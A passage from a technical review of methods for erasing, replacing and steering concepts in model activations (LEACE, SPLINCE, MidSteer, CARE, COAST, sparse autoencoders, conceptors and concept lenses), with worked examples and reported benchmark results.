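and μ is the average activation over all the texts. LEACE therefore still subtracts along v. What changes is how it measures the amount k to subtract, because Σ⁻¹ reduces the influence of directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. As Gaintseva and colleagues proved, projecting out v is the special case in which the average activation is zero, every number has a variance of 1 and no two numbers vary together.

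LEACE protects sentences about non-royal people better than it protects the queen, as a simplified version of the queen example shows. If we keep only the numbers for royalty and person, the vector from the mixed texts is v = (1, 0.8). We assume that within each set of texts the two numbers vary independently, with a variance of 1 for royalty and 4 for person. For each unit of person in an activation, ordinary projection removes 0.8/1.64, or about 0.49, copies of v. LEACE removes only about 0.17, because differences in the person number are common and are a weak sign of royalty. It therefore changes a sentence about a non-royal woman less. But LEACE does not repair a contaminated contrast set, so each copy of v removed from the queen still takes 0.8 units of person with it.

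LEACE also makes the two sets of texts indistinguishable rather than making the monarchs non-royal. It keeps the overall average fixed and moves both sets' averages to it. If half of the texts are about monarchs, both sets end up averaging (0.5, 0.6, 0.3) on the original three axes, so the texts in each set are half royal on average.

This is clearest in a variant called Oracle LEACE, for cases where the researcher knows the label z of each text (1 with the concept, 0 without it). For a yes-or-no concept, its formula becomes

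r = h − (z − p) v

where p is the share of texts with the concept. If p is a half, the method subtracts half of v from the monarch texts and adds half of v to all the others. Constant subtraction thus turns out to be the smallest possible correction when the labels are known, as long as the other texts move too.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a score can still be useful for ranking when texts with and without a concept have the same average score. If three texts with the concept score 1, 1 and 1, and three without it score 0, 0 and 3, both averages are 1, but a randomly chosen text with the concept outscores one without it two thirds of the time.

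The paper also contrasts this overall condition with one that applies separately within each category of the task. In the queen example, the overall difference between monarch texts and mixed texts is (1, 0.8). Among texts about people, the person component is the same on both sides, so the difference is (1, 0). Requiring the averages to match within that category therefore removes only royalty. This has the same effect as a matched contrast set but needs category labels instead of new texts.

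### Preserving a second concept exactly

LEACE minimises the total change to the activations, without regard to which information the change destroys. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second condition. If P is the matrix that performs the edit, z is the concept to remove and y is the information to keep, they require

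P Σ_xz = 0 and P Σ_xy = Σ_xy

where Σ_xz is the list of covariances between the activation and z, and Σ_xy is the same for y. Among all matrices that meet both conditions, they choose the one that changes the activations least. The authors call the method SPLICE, and later papers call it SPLINCE.

In the example with a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), suppose a and b are the directions of the two covariances. SPLINCE then maps a to zero and leaves the neighbour b unchanged, so a + b becomes b. The score for b falls from 1.6 to 1, the value for an activation that contains only b. The earlier formula instead kept the score for b at 1.6 and gave (0, 2).

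The main test in language models used sentences about professions, such as "the plumber wanted that", and measured whether the model predicted "he" or "she" next. Each profession was rated on how strongly stereotype associates it with men and on how far the word is factually male. The second rating separates "waiter" from "waitress". Holstege and colleagues removed the stereotype from the final layer's activations and tried to keep the factual gender.

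Before the edit, each unit of stereotype multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.6 to 4.0, depending on the model. All three methods brought this factor to between 0.79 and 0.88, where 1 would mean no effect. The methods differed in how they affected factual gender. The table shows how much one unit of factual gender multiplied the same odds. The projection is SAL, which removes the direction of Σ_xz without using Σ.

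| Model | Unedited | Projection | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.8 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

The projection removed most of the effect of factual gender along with the stereotype, while LEACE kept more of that effect. SPLINCE preserves a covariance exactly, but this did not preserve the models' behaviour exactly. Factual gender had a larger effect than before in the two Llama 2 models and a smaller one in Llama 3.

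Something similar happened when the researchers removed smiling from CelebA photographs while preserving glasses, using a sample in which the two almost always went together. The method kept the information about glasses by exaggerating it, making the images darker around the eyes of people with glasses and lighter around the eyes of people without them.

Holstege and colleagues also proved a limit on what any such method can achieve. If someone trains a new linear classifier after the edit, without penalising large weights, then SPLINCE, LEACE and ordinary projection all lead to the same predictions, because they delete the same direction and differ only in how they arrange what remains. SPLINCE therefore saves no more information than the others, but it keeps that information where the network's existing weights can use it, which matters when a researcher edits a language model without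 retraining it.

The user has to specify in advance what the method should preserve. The method also prioritises preserving this over keeping the total change small, so it can distort the activations, and the researchers report that it sometimes fails in middle layers. Steering is usually done in those layers, so the good results in the final layer may not carry over.

### Replacing a concept in one direction

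Gaintseva and colleagues extended LEACE from removing concepts to replacing them. Their method, MidSteer, takes the covariance s between the activation and the label for the old concept, and the covariance t for the new one. For a single pair of concepts, it reduces to

r = h + k (t − s), where k = sᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (sᵀΣ⁻¹s)

The formula measures how much of the old concept an activation contains, removes that much of s, and adds the same amount of t. If t is zero, the formula is LEACE. Whatever s and t have in common stays in the activation, just as the general idea of a country remained when China replaced France.

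The researchers compared three ways of turning horses into motorcycles in the image model Stable Diffusion XL: the ordinary reflection described earlier, a reflection corrected with covariances in the manner of LEACE, and MidSteer. The first two columns of the table give CLIP's score for the presence of a motorcycle. The last two give the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much the edited pictures differ as a group from the originals, for animals that should have stayed the same. A lower FID is better.

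| Method | Motorcycle score, horse prompts | Motorcycle score, motorcycle prompts | Change to cows | Change to dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 49.1 | 70.7 | – | – |
| ordinary reflection | 69.5 | 52.9 | 42.7 | 28.6 |
| reflection with covariances | 68.8 | 53.3 | 25.2 | 20.8 |
| MidSteer | 68.7 | 70.7 | 23.9 | 20.7 |

All three methods turned horses into motorcycles about equally well. Using covariances accounted for nearly all of the improvement for cows and dogs, but preventing motorcycles from turning into horses required the one-way formula. The covariance methods were worse for pictures of legislators, which they changed slightly more than the ordinary reflection did.

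Using covariances also prevented the collapse that steering from toxicity to helpfulness had caused in Llama-2-7B-chat. The reflection with covariances scored 8.47 on unrelated topics and MidSteer scored 8.48, at the same strength that had cut this score to 3.11 without covariances. MidSteer also lowered toxicity to 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas the ordinary reflection left it almost unchanged, near 0.37. This is good evidence that some of the damage from plain steering comes from the method rather than the concepts. However, estimating Σ requires data, and the researchers used 50,000 samples. MidSteer also needs a suitable replacement concept, and it fails if the old concept is barely represented linearly at the chosen layer.

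### Computing a direction from the concepts to keep

A covariance matrix can also describe a few chosen concepts instead of text or pictures in general. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) uses this idea in CARE, a method that edits the vectors through which each word of a prompt influences the picture in Stable Diffusion.

CARE modifies an earlier method, AdaVD, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space*. AdaVD projects out the vector t of the unwanted concept, and does so less strongly for words only weakly related to it. Its developers added that adjustment because projection alone sometimes removed too much. CARE keeps the adjustment but replaces t with

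d = Σ⁻¹t, where Σ = BᵀB/M + γI

The M rows of B, usually six, are the vectors of the concepts to keep. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ shrinks the parts of t shared with the kept concepts. When γ is very large, d points the same way as t and CARE becomes AdaVD. As γ approaches zero, d approaches the part of t perpendicular to all the kept concepts, and removing it leaves any combination of them unchanged.

In this limit, CARE gives a different result for the activation a + b when b is the concept to keep. It removes the part of a perpendicular to b, (0.64, −0.48), which leaves (0.96, 1.28), or 1.6b.

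| Edit | Result | Score for a | Score for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| project out a | (0, 0.8) | 0 | 0.64 |
| remove a, fix the score for b | (0, 2) | 0 | 1.6 |
| SPLINCE, preserve b | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1 |
| CARE, γ near zero | (0.96, 1.28) | 0.96 | 1.6 |

In the last two rows, the remaining score for a comes entirely from b, since any activation that contains b also scores on a. Reducing that score to zero would therefore require distorting b, even with better estimates of the vectors.

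In tests on celebrities, cartoon characters and painting styles, CARE usually changed the kept concepts less than AdaVD did. Erasing Bruce Lee with CARE lowered his CLIP score from 30.8 to 18.4, compared with 20.7 for AdaVD, and changed pictures of Tom Cruise by 5.9, compared with 13.1 for AdaVD. But CARE changed pictures of Anne Hathaway slightly more than AdaVD did when erasing Melania Trump. It also left Mickey Mouse more recognisable when erasing him together with Snoopy, with a score of 22.6, compared with 19.9 for AdaVD.

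CARE's detailed results for cartoon characters are less favourable than its headline ones. After CARE erased Snoopy, the CLIP score for SpongeBob fell from 27.3 to 22.7 and the score for Mickey fell from 26.5 to 23.9. AdaVD left both scores almost unchanged. But CARE preserved both characters better as measured by Fréchet inception distance, and the researchers treat the CLIP scores of kept concepts as secondary. The evidence for CARE is stronger for celebrities, where the scores of kept people barely changed.

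CARE can also protect the kept concepts so strongly that it fails to erase the target. In a smaller test, γ = 0.1 left Bruce Lee's score at 30.0, close to the unedited model, whereas γ = 0.2 lowered it to 17.2. The table suggests that this happens because CARE removes only what the target does not share with the kept concepts, which leaves the shared part in place. With one kept concept at a cosine of 0.943, an activation containing only the target would retain 89 per cent of its score.

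The choice of kept concepts had a similar effect. Protecting people closely related to Bruce Lee, instead of the usual six, made both erasure and preservation worse. Lee's score after erasure rose to 22.9, and the change to the test pictures of Tom Cruise rose from 6.5 to 10.0.

### Avoiding directions in which activations vary

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, apply covariance to steering a language model towards a chosen direction. They define the damage from changing an activation h into x as the average squared change in its score over all the other features f in the network:

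average of (f·(x − h))² = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

Nobody can list every feature, so COAST estimates Σ from the activations on a sample of text. (This Σ is a second-moment matrix, which is a covariance matrix without the average subtracted.) COAST then searches for the x that does the least damage while having the same length as h and a chosen cosine similarity to the target direction d.

If the length did not have to stay the same, the best change would point along Σ⁻¹d, which has the same form as CARE's direction. LEACE subtracts along v and uses Σ⁻¹v only to decide how much to subtract. Unlike LEACE, COAST therefore changes the direction of the edit, so it is better suited to preserving the subject, provided that the subject's features contribute strongly to Σ.

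The damage measure closely tracked the loss of ability on six benchmarks with Qwen2.5-14B, where its correlation with accuracy was below −0.9. But the data points came from different steering strengths, and stronger steering increases any measure of change, so a simple distance between x and h might have correlated with accuracy almost as strongly.

The comparison with Slerp is more informative because Slerp, like COAST, keeps the activation's length, but rotates it straight towards the target without using Σ. Averaged over steering strengths, the two methods' accuracy differed by no more than about 0.3 percentage points in any of the four models. COAST steered more successfully in three of them, by 0.2 to 2.1 points, and less successfully in the fourth. It did better on mathematical word problems in all four, by 0.3 to 2.3 points. At the same level of steering success, COAST was up to 20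 per cent more accurate than adding a vector, but Slerp's results suggest that most of that advantage comes from keeping the activation's length.

### Whether the directions in the covariance matter

Multiplying a concept vector by the inverse covariance Σ⁻¹ shrinks it most along the directions in which activations vary most. Any improvement could depend on which directions shrink, which would mean that Σ contains information about related concepts, or it could come from shrinking the vector regardless of direction.

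Acharya and colleagues designed a control that separates these explanations. They used a matrix computed from the vectors with which a model scores its output words. Park and colleagues proposed the geometry this matrix defines, in which concepts that can vary independently should be perpendicular. The task was to predict a concept's vector in one language from its vector in another, after whitening, which rescales the space so that variation is equal in every direction. The control kept the amounts of variation in the matrix but assigned them to random directions.

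Across 17 models and four pairs of languages, real whitening beat no whitening in 50.3 per cent of comparisons, and the random version did so in 51.0 per cent. Both rates are close to chance, and the difference between them is not statistically significant (p = 0.95). The test involved translation between languages rather than concept removal, and its whitening matrix was computed from output words rather than activations. The result does not contradict those for LEACE or MidSteer, but it is a reason not to conclude that whitening captures a model's concepts merely because it helps.

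Another of their findings supports the reasoning behind COAST. They separated the directions in which the output vectors vary most from those in which they vary least, then added the part of a concept vector that lay in each group. In Gemma and Llama models, the high-variance parts raised perplexity more, so changes there did more damage. They also found that concept vectors lie mostly in the low-variance directions. Vectors from sparse autoencoders and linear classifiers showed the same pattern, so subtraction cancelling what paired words share cannot be the only cause. If something similar holds for the matrix that COAST uses, an ordinary concept vector already avoids much of the damage, which could explain why COAST and Slerp performed so similarly.

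The comparisons of COAST with Slerp and of MidSteer with ordinary reflection cannot settle the question, because the simpler method in each pair shrinks nothing. CARE comes closer, because it was also tested with random and unrelated kept concepts, and both gave worse results than the chosen set. For LEACE, the control used by Acharya and colleagues would be easy to apply. If Σ were replaced with a matrix that has the same amounts of variation but in random directions, LEACE would still remove the difference of means exactly, so both versions would erase the concept equally well by that standard. Any difference in how well the subject survived would then be due to the directions.

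## Learned decompositions: sparse autoencoders, subspaces and attention heads

Several of the linear corrections require a researcher to name the concepts to protect, but often nobody knows in advance what else a concept vector contains. Other methods therefore learn the parts of a vector from data, so that a researcher can inspect them and subtract only the intended ones.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

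A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. For an activation x, it computes

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each number in z is a latent, and each latent has its own direction, a column of W_dec. The function σ sets most latents to zero, for example by keeping only the largest few. Training adjusts the weights so that x̂ comes close to x, and many versions also penalize having many active latents. Nobody specifies what the directions should mean, so researchers label the latents afterwards, usually by having a language model read the texts that activate each one.

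To edit an activation, a researcher can set one latent z_f to a chosen value α, rebuild the activation, and add back the error x − x̂ so that nothing else changes. The other terms cancel, which leaves

x′ = x + (α − z_f) d_f

where d_f is the direction of that latent. Setting the latent to zero therefore subtracts z_f copies of d_f. Tokens on which the latent is inactive stay as they were. But the edit still removes everything that d_f contains, so it helps only if d_f stands for one concept.

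### How an autoencoder merges correlated features

An autoencoder can mix two features even if the network stores them along perpendicular directions. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) demonstrated this with artificial activations that contain at most two features and an autoencoder with a single latent. When the features were independent, the latent learned one of them without mixing in the other. When a specific feature appeared only alongside a general one, the latent learned mostly the general feature plus some of the specific one. When the features tended not to occur together, the latent learned one feature minus some of the other.

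Royalty and person are related in this way, since every monarch is a person. Suppose that 10 per cent of tokens are about monarchs, with the activation (1, 1) for royalty and person, and 30 per cent are about commoners, with the activation (0, 1). The rest contain neither. A latent with the direction (0, 1) would rebuild every commoner perfectly but miss the royalty of every monarch, for an average squared error of 0.10. Tilting the direction to about (0.29, 0.96) lowers the error to 0.07, because the better fit to monarchs outweighs the small error added on commoners. Training minimises this error, so it produces the tilted direction. A penalty on active latents does not prevent this, because the latent is active on the same tokens either way.

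A researcher could easily mislabel this latent as "royalty", because its value is 1.25 on monarchs and 0.96 on commoners, so the strongest examples would all be monarchs. Setting the latent to zero on a monarch leaves (0.64, −0.19), which removes the person component and keeps most of the royalty component.

Chanin and colleagues call this merging "feature hedging". Adding latents reduces it but worsens another problem, called feature absorption. With two latents, the autoencoder could represent a monarch as a person plus royalty, but both latents would have to be active. Training penalizes active latents, so it favors giving the royalty latent the direction (1, 1) and switching the person latent off for monarchs. Setting the royalty latent to zero on a monarch would then remove the person too, leaving (0, 0). Similarly, in a language model, a latent for American cities might be inactive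 on "New York" and "Detroit" because each has its own latent.

To measure hedging in real models, the researchers added 64 new latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training. If an old latent had included part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's direction should shift along the new latent's direction. They compared this shift with shifts along random directions and with those in a copy trained equally long without new latents. In Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much greater in autoencoders with 4,096 latents or fewer than in larger ones, but even those with 65,536 latents had some. Matryoshka autoencoders, which must also rebuild each activation from the first few latents alone, reduce absorption but increase hedging.

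### Dissecting a steering vector

Hiramatsu and colleagues train a small autoencoder on the differences that make up a concept vector, rather than on general text. Their main example is a vector for medical text. They used 8,192 question-and-answer pairs from PubMedQA, a collection of biomedical research questions, and 8,192 from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. They set aside a fifth of each for validation and recorded the activations at every token of the answers.

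They then matched each medical activation to the general activation with the highest cosine similarity, searching within small batches so that a few general activations could not dominate the matches. Subtracting a close match should cancel the token and leave the difference in context.

This pairing can partly make up for a poor contrast set. Among the mixed texts in the queen example, the closest match for the queen (1, 1, 1) would be a non-royal woman (0, 1, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0.82, compared with 0.58 for a non-royal man (0, 1, 0). Subtracting the closest match leaves (1, 0, 0), which is royalty alone. This works only if the contrast set contains a suitable match.

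The autoencoder has only 16 latents, about four of which are active for each difference. It has no decoder bias b_dec, so it has to rebuild every difference by adding up some of its 16 directions. The researchers also did not subtract the average difference from the data before training. Using a bias or subtracting the average would have removed what the differences have in common, which is largely the concept vector itself.

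To find out what a direction means, they steered a model with it on ten general instructions. A language model compared the steered answers with the unsteered ones and described the difference. Other language-model judges then discarded directions unrelated to medicine, directions whose description did not match their effect on 128 further instructions, and near-duplicates.

In a later layer of Qwen2.5-7B, four directions remained. They produced text about cell signalling and gene regulation, medical treatment, research studies, and diseases and their complications. The original vector had produced text on a mixture of topics, including mouse models, immune signalling, scientific studies and the fuel that cars burn in heavy traffic.

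The researchers measured consistency by steering on 128 instructions and having a judge name the main new concept in each answer. The table shows how similar these names were to each other, measured by the average cosine similarity between their text embeddings, with the number of surviving directions in brackets. The last two columns are for simpler ways of choosing the candidates. Singular vectors are perpendicular directions that account for as much of the differences between paired activations as possible, and each random candidate is one of those differences.

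| Model and layer | Difference of means | Autoencoder | Singular vectors | Random differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 13 | 0.185 | 0.331 (4) | 0.396 (4) | 0.209 (3) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 | 0.205 | 0.329 (4) | 0.452 (3) | 0.187 (2) |
| Llama3.1-8B, layer 15 | 0.176 | 0.455 (2) | 0.554 (5) | 0.249 (1) |
| Llama3.1-8B, layer 23 | 0.143 | 0.406 (4) | 0.325 (1) | 0.389 (2) |

The autoencoder's directions were more consistent than the difference of means in every case. Filtering explains some of this, because it also raised the scores of randomly chosen differences above that of the difference of means in three of the four cases. Singular vectors, which require no training, did better than the autoencoder in three cases, although some of them matched unrelated topics (climate change and neural networks). The medical results are therefore good evidence that a concept vector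 has separable parts, but weak evidence that an autoencoder is needed to find them. On a second dataset, of safe and unsafe answers, the method also split the vector into more specific topics, and autoencoders with more latents split it more finely.

The trained autoencoders rebuilt the difference-of-means vectors closely from their parts, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to the originals. But the division into parts is not unique. A second run with a different random seed found similar medical topics but gave six usable directions in each Qwen layer instead of four.

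Hiramatsu and colleagues also note that their directions leave out many biomedical concepts, that the method needs a lot of data, and that they used language models as judges at almost every stage, with no human labels to check them against. The steering was very strong, with added vectors between 0.6 and 1.2 times as long as a typical activation, compared with about a third as long in the experiments on adjectives.

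Feature hedging is also a concern with only 16 latents. The narrowest autoencoders in which Chanin and colleagues measured it had 128. Hiramatsu and colleagues chose so few latents because medical answers contain fewer concepts than text in general, but those answers surely contain more than 16. Some of the directions may therefore blend concepts that often occur together, such as diseases and patients. The medical experiments would not have detected this, because the researchers did not subtract a part and check what remained.

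### Filtering a concept vector

Another approach takes less compute because it uses an existing autoencoder to remove noise from a concept vector. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran both sets of texts through a general autoencoder and calculated how much each latent's average value differed between the two sets. They kept the k latents with the largest differences, set the rest to zero, rebuilt the activations and computed the difference of means from the rebuilt activations.

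Because they also added back the reconstruction error, the result is

v′ = v − Σ Δⱼ dⱼ

where the sum runs over the discarded latents, Δⱼ is the difference in the average value of latent j, and dⱼ is its direction. The method removes small differences, which are often accidents of a small sample. It cannot remove a large unintended difference. If most of the frightened texts are set in hospitals, the latents for hospitals will have some of the largest differences of all, so the cleaned fear vector will still contain hospitals.

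Zhao and colleagues tested six traits of an AI assistant, including sycophancy and refusal, on Llama-3.1-8B, with 50 prompts for each. Steering with the ordinary vectors increased the share of answers with the desired trait by an average of 19.7 percentage points. Cleaning the vectors by keeping only 1,000 of the autoencoder's 131,072 latents raised the increase to 23.3 points, or 11 more answers out of 300 than with the ordinary vectors. Keeping 5,000 gave 19.0 points. When they computed the vectors with a linear classifier instead of a difference of means, cleaning reduced the success rate for one trait, coordination with other AI systems, from 24 per cent to at most 12 per cent.

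In a separate test, amplifying the discarded latents instead of removing them usually made steering less successful. Those latents can therefore interfere with steering, even though removing them helps only a little.

### Suppressing a concept by degrees

A latent that several concepts share may take different values for each, but setting it to zero discards them all. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) measured how much concepts overlap in Gemma-2-2B's own activations and in the latents of its autoencoders. For each of four parts of speech, they took the 80 most active dimensions or latents. All four parts of speech shared about 38 per cent of these in the model's activations and 18 per cent in an autoencoder with 16,000 latents. The overlap was even smaller in an autoencoder with 65,000 latents.

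Their remedy is to suppress each value according to how typical it is of the unwanted concept. For every latent, they estimate the distribution of its values in texts about each of k concepts. If the latent has the value x, the probability that the text is about concept i is

π = fᵢ(x) / (f₁(x) + … + f_k(x))

where fᵢ is the distribution for concept i and all concepts are equally likely beforehand. The method replaces x with (1 − π)x. It leaves x alone if it lies more than 2.5 standard deviations from the latent's average for concept i, where the estimates are unreliable.

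For example, suppose a latent's value of 3 is three times as common in sports news as in all other news combined. Then π is 0.75, and the method reduces the value from 3 to 0.75. If the latent instead has a value that almost never occurs in sports news, the method barely changes it.

The researchers tested how well this removed a model's ability to recognise one category of text without harming its ability to recognise others. With a 65,000-latent autoencoder and a set of news articles, accuracy on the target category fell by 60 percentage points more than accuracy on the others. Applying the same method directly to the model's activations gave a gap of 35 points. Across all datasets and autoencoders, the autoencoder version did better in 38 of 40 comparisons.

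The autoencoder had no such advantage when the researchers set the concept's most active latents to zero. This gave better results than doing the same to the model's activations in only 19 of 40 comparisons. In the news test, zeroing produced the same 60-point gap as graded suppression but raised perplexity by 4.8 instead of 0.2. On parts of speech, it harmed the other categories as much as the target. An autoencoder with less overlap therefore helps only if the edit accounts for the remaining overlap.

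Graded suppression does not fully protect what the concepts share. If a latent for "person" behaves identically in all four categories of news, π is a quarter for each category, so removing any one category also suppresses that latent by a quarter. With only two categories, such as royal and non-royal people, it would be suppressed by half. The method also needs labelled texts for every category it is meant to spare.

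### Comparisons with simpler methods

A more complicated method is worth using only if it outperforms a simpler one. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders with a dozen other techniques on 500 concepts. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training examples, half of which contained the concept. The detection test also included texts that used a related word in a different sense, so that a method could not succeed just by recognising the word.

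In the steering test, the model had to follow ordinary instructions while including the concept in its answer. A language model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them, for example by ignoring the instruction, gets 0 overall.

The table shows average results for two Gemma 2 models. A detection score of 1 means every text with the concept ranked above every text without it, and 0.5 is chance. ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, trains one vector for both tasks.

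| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| autoencoder, latent chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| autoencoder, latent chosen from the training examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

Asking the model for the concept worked best for steering. The difference of means beat the autoencoder at both steering and detection, and took much less compute. Choosing latents from the training examples made the autoencoder far better at detection but no better at steering, so a latent can detect a concept well without giving control over it. Detection may also depend heavily on vocabulary, because a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

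In Wu and colleagues' experiments, a stronger vector made the answers less relevant to the instruction with every steering method. These answers may have lost their subject, but Wu and colleagues were adding concepts rather than subtracting them, and they did not examine which parts of the answers changed.

They also acknowledged that some of the autoencoder's failures came from its labels, which a language model had written and which often described single words instead of broader ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested better labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions, and looked for latents whose activity matched a tag. A good match had to be active on most posts with the tag and on few posts without it. A latent for sport in general would fail this test for "baseball", because it would also be active on posts about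 other sports. The test is also useful for subtraction, since setting that latent to zero to remove baseball would remove sport in general too.

With these labels, autoencoders steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA on several forums, but less well than prompting. The comparison favours autoencoders somewhat, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches, while AxBench tested concepts from the existing list of labels. Autoencoders therefore contain some good steering directions, but may not have one for every concept a researcher might want to remove. Jørgensen and Hansen describe this kind of steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

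### A fair test of side effects

None of these steering scores measures whether an edit changed other facts about the same subject. *RAVEL* (2024) introduced a benchmark that tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity without changing its others. For example, if an edit makes the model say that Paris is in Japan, the model should still say that people there speak French.

Both requirements are necessary because only a method that separates the attributes can meet both. An edit that does nothing preserves every other attribute but doesn't change the country. Replacing the whole activation for "Paris" with the one for "Tokyo" can change the country, but it can change the other attributes too.

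This standard is stricter than the one Anthropic's researchers used when they swapped France for China and expected every answer about the country to change. A test's designer has to decide which facts an edit should change and which should stay the same. For the queen, a fair test would remove her royalty and check that the model still treats her as a woman with the same name and age, though it is less clear whether she should still live in a palace.

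*RAVEL* compared five families of methods on Llama 2-7B. The best was a version of distributed alignment search trained on several objectives at once. Distributed alignment search uses labelled examples to learn a set of directions. Some attributes were more entangled than others, and attributes became easier to separate in later layers.

Researchers now also use *RAVEL* to compare autoencoders, as part of a collection of tests called SAEBench. Two other SAEBench tests also look well suited to measuring entanglement. In one, researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as a set in which all the doctors are men, then remove the latents for gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. In the other, they remove the latents for one class and compare the damage to that class with the damage to others. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checked whether the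 SAEBench tests give dependable results.

Both tests were unreliable. When they removed 500 latents, the scores fell as the autoencoders trained, as if training made them worse. The test that compares damage between classes was also very noisy. When it removed 50 latents, its score for the same autoencoder varied between random seeds by 23 per cent of its average, compared with 0.2 per cent for *RAVEL*'s overall score. *RAVEL*'s overall score was also one of only seven measures out of 34 that could reliably tell similar autoencoders apart.

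Chanin could not check *RAVEL* against known features, because it requires a real language model, whose true features nobody knows. *RAVEL*'s low noise means it measures something consistently, which is necessary but not sufficient for a good test of entanglement.

### Soft subspaces

A concept such as sentiment may occupy several directions, in which case no single vector can represent all of it. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, use a matrix instead. They collect N activations as the rows of a matrix X and compute

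C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹, where R = XᵀX/N

The matrix C is a conceptor, and α controls how much of each activation it keeps. If the activations have an average squared value of s along a direction, C multiplies their component in that direction by s/(s + α⁻²). With α = 10, this factor is 0.99 for s = 1, 0.5 for s = 0.01 and about 0.01 for s = 0.0001. A conceptor can therefore keep part of a component, whereas ordinary projection either keeps all of it or removes it.

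To steer, the researchers replace an activation h with a mixture of h and Ch, or with a multiple of Ch alone. This preserves whatever resembles the training sentences and shrinks everything else. To remove a concept, they use I − C, which does the opposite. They can also combine two conceptors A and B into one that keeps only what both let through:

A AND B = (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

They computed each conceptor from 100 pairs of sentences and pooled both sides, so the sentiment conceptor came from positive and negative sentences together. In the Gemma models, the ten main directions of the pooled sentiment activations contained at least 95 per cent of the squared length of the difference of means, compared with only about 10 per cent for the ten main directions of either side alone.

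But pooling makes removal riskier, because R also includes everything the two sides have in common. Take a perfectly matched contrast between monarchs, (1, 1), and commoners, (0, 1), with royalty first and person second. Pooling equal numbers of both gives

R = [[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]

With α = 10, applying I − C to the monarch leaves about (0.02, 0.00). The person disappears along with the royalty because every activation in the data contained a person. A matched contrast set protects the subject when a researcher subtracts a difference of means, but here it helps erase the subject.

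In one experiment, conceptors suppressed one topic while promoting a related one. The researchers built conceptors for abortion and for LGBTQ rights, whose ten leading directions had an overlap of about 0.50, where 1 means that they span the same space. They then applied the combination "abortion AND NOT LGBTQ rights" while a model answered 300 multiple-choice questions about political priorities. The probability of the option about only abortion rose from 0.20 to 0.27, and the probability of the option about only LGBTQ rights fell from 0.31 to 0.22. Because this combination keeps only what abortion does not share with LGBTQ rights, the experiment does not test whether shared content survives.

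For ordinary steering, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues counted how often a steered answer scored higher on the target concept than the unsteered one. On 500 new prompts in Gemma-2-2B, answers steered with the sentiment conceptor did so 68 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for both simpler methods. The advantage was smaller for political leaning (53 against 50 per cent) and depression (54 against 50). Their DiffMean method subtracts the average of random sentences from the average of both sides of the concept, so these results do not show that conceptors work better than an ordinary difference between the averages of positive and negative texts.

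Conceptors also caused fewer breakdowns, which the researchers defined as answers averaging more than twice the normal length. Mixing Ch with the original activation led to breakdowns in 13 per cent of settings, compared with 30 per cent for their version of DiffMean and 58 per cent for adding the average activation. Replacing the activation completely with Ch raised the breakdown rate to 38 per cent, so much of the stability came from keeping some of the original activation.

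### Separating meaning from spelling

The model's weights can also reveal which information belongs together. An attention head is a part of a layer that copies information from earlier tokens to later ones. Its V and O matrices determine what it copies. V reads from the activation at the earlier token, and O writes the result into the residual stream at the later one.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that models use different attention heads to copy a word's meaning and its exact tokens. Concept heads copy whole words by meaning and help with tasks such as translation. Token heads copy text literally, which models need for nonsense strings. When the researchers disabled the token heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated word for word, preserving much of its meaning.

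In their work on vector arithmetic, Feucht and colleagues used these heads to extract the meaning from an activation. They added up the products of the two matrices over the 80 strongest concept heads in Llama 2-7B:

L = Σ OV

Multiplying an activation by L gives roughly what the concept heads would copy from it. The researchers call L a concept lens, and they built a token lens the same way from the token heads.

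They then repeated the classic word arithmetic. To ask which city is to China as Athens is to Greece, they computed

L·Athens − L·Greece + L·China

and looked for the nearest word among all the words in the task. With the concept lens, they found the right word, in this case "Beijing", up to 80 per cent of the time. Using the activations directly gave 47 per cent. The token lens did better when the answer depended on spelling, as in "coding" − "code" + "dance" = "dancing". Plural nouns worked with either lens, perhaps because a plural changes both the meaning and the spelling.

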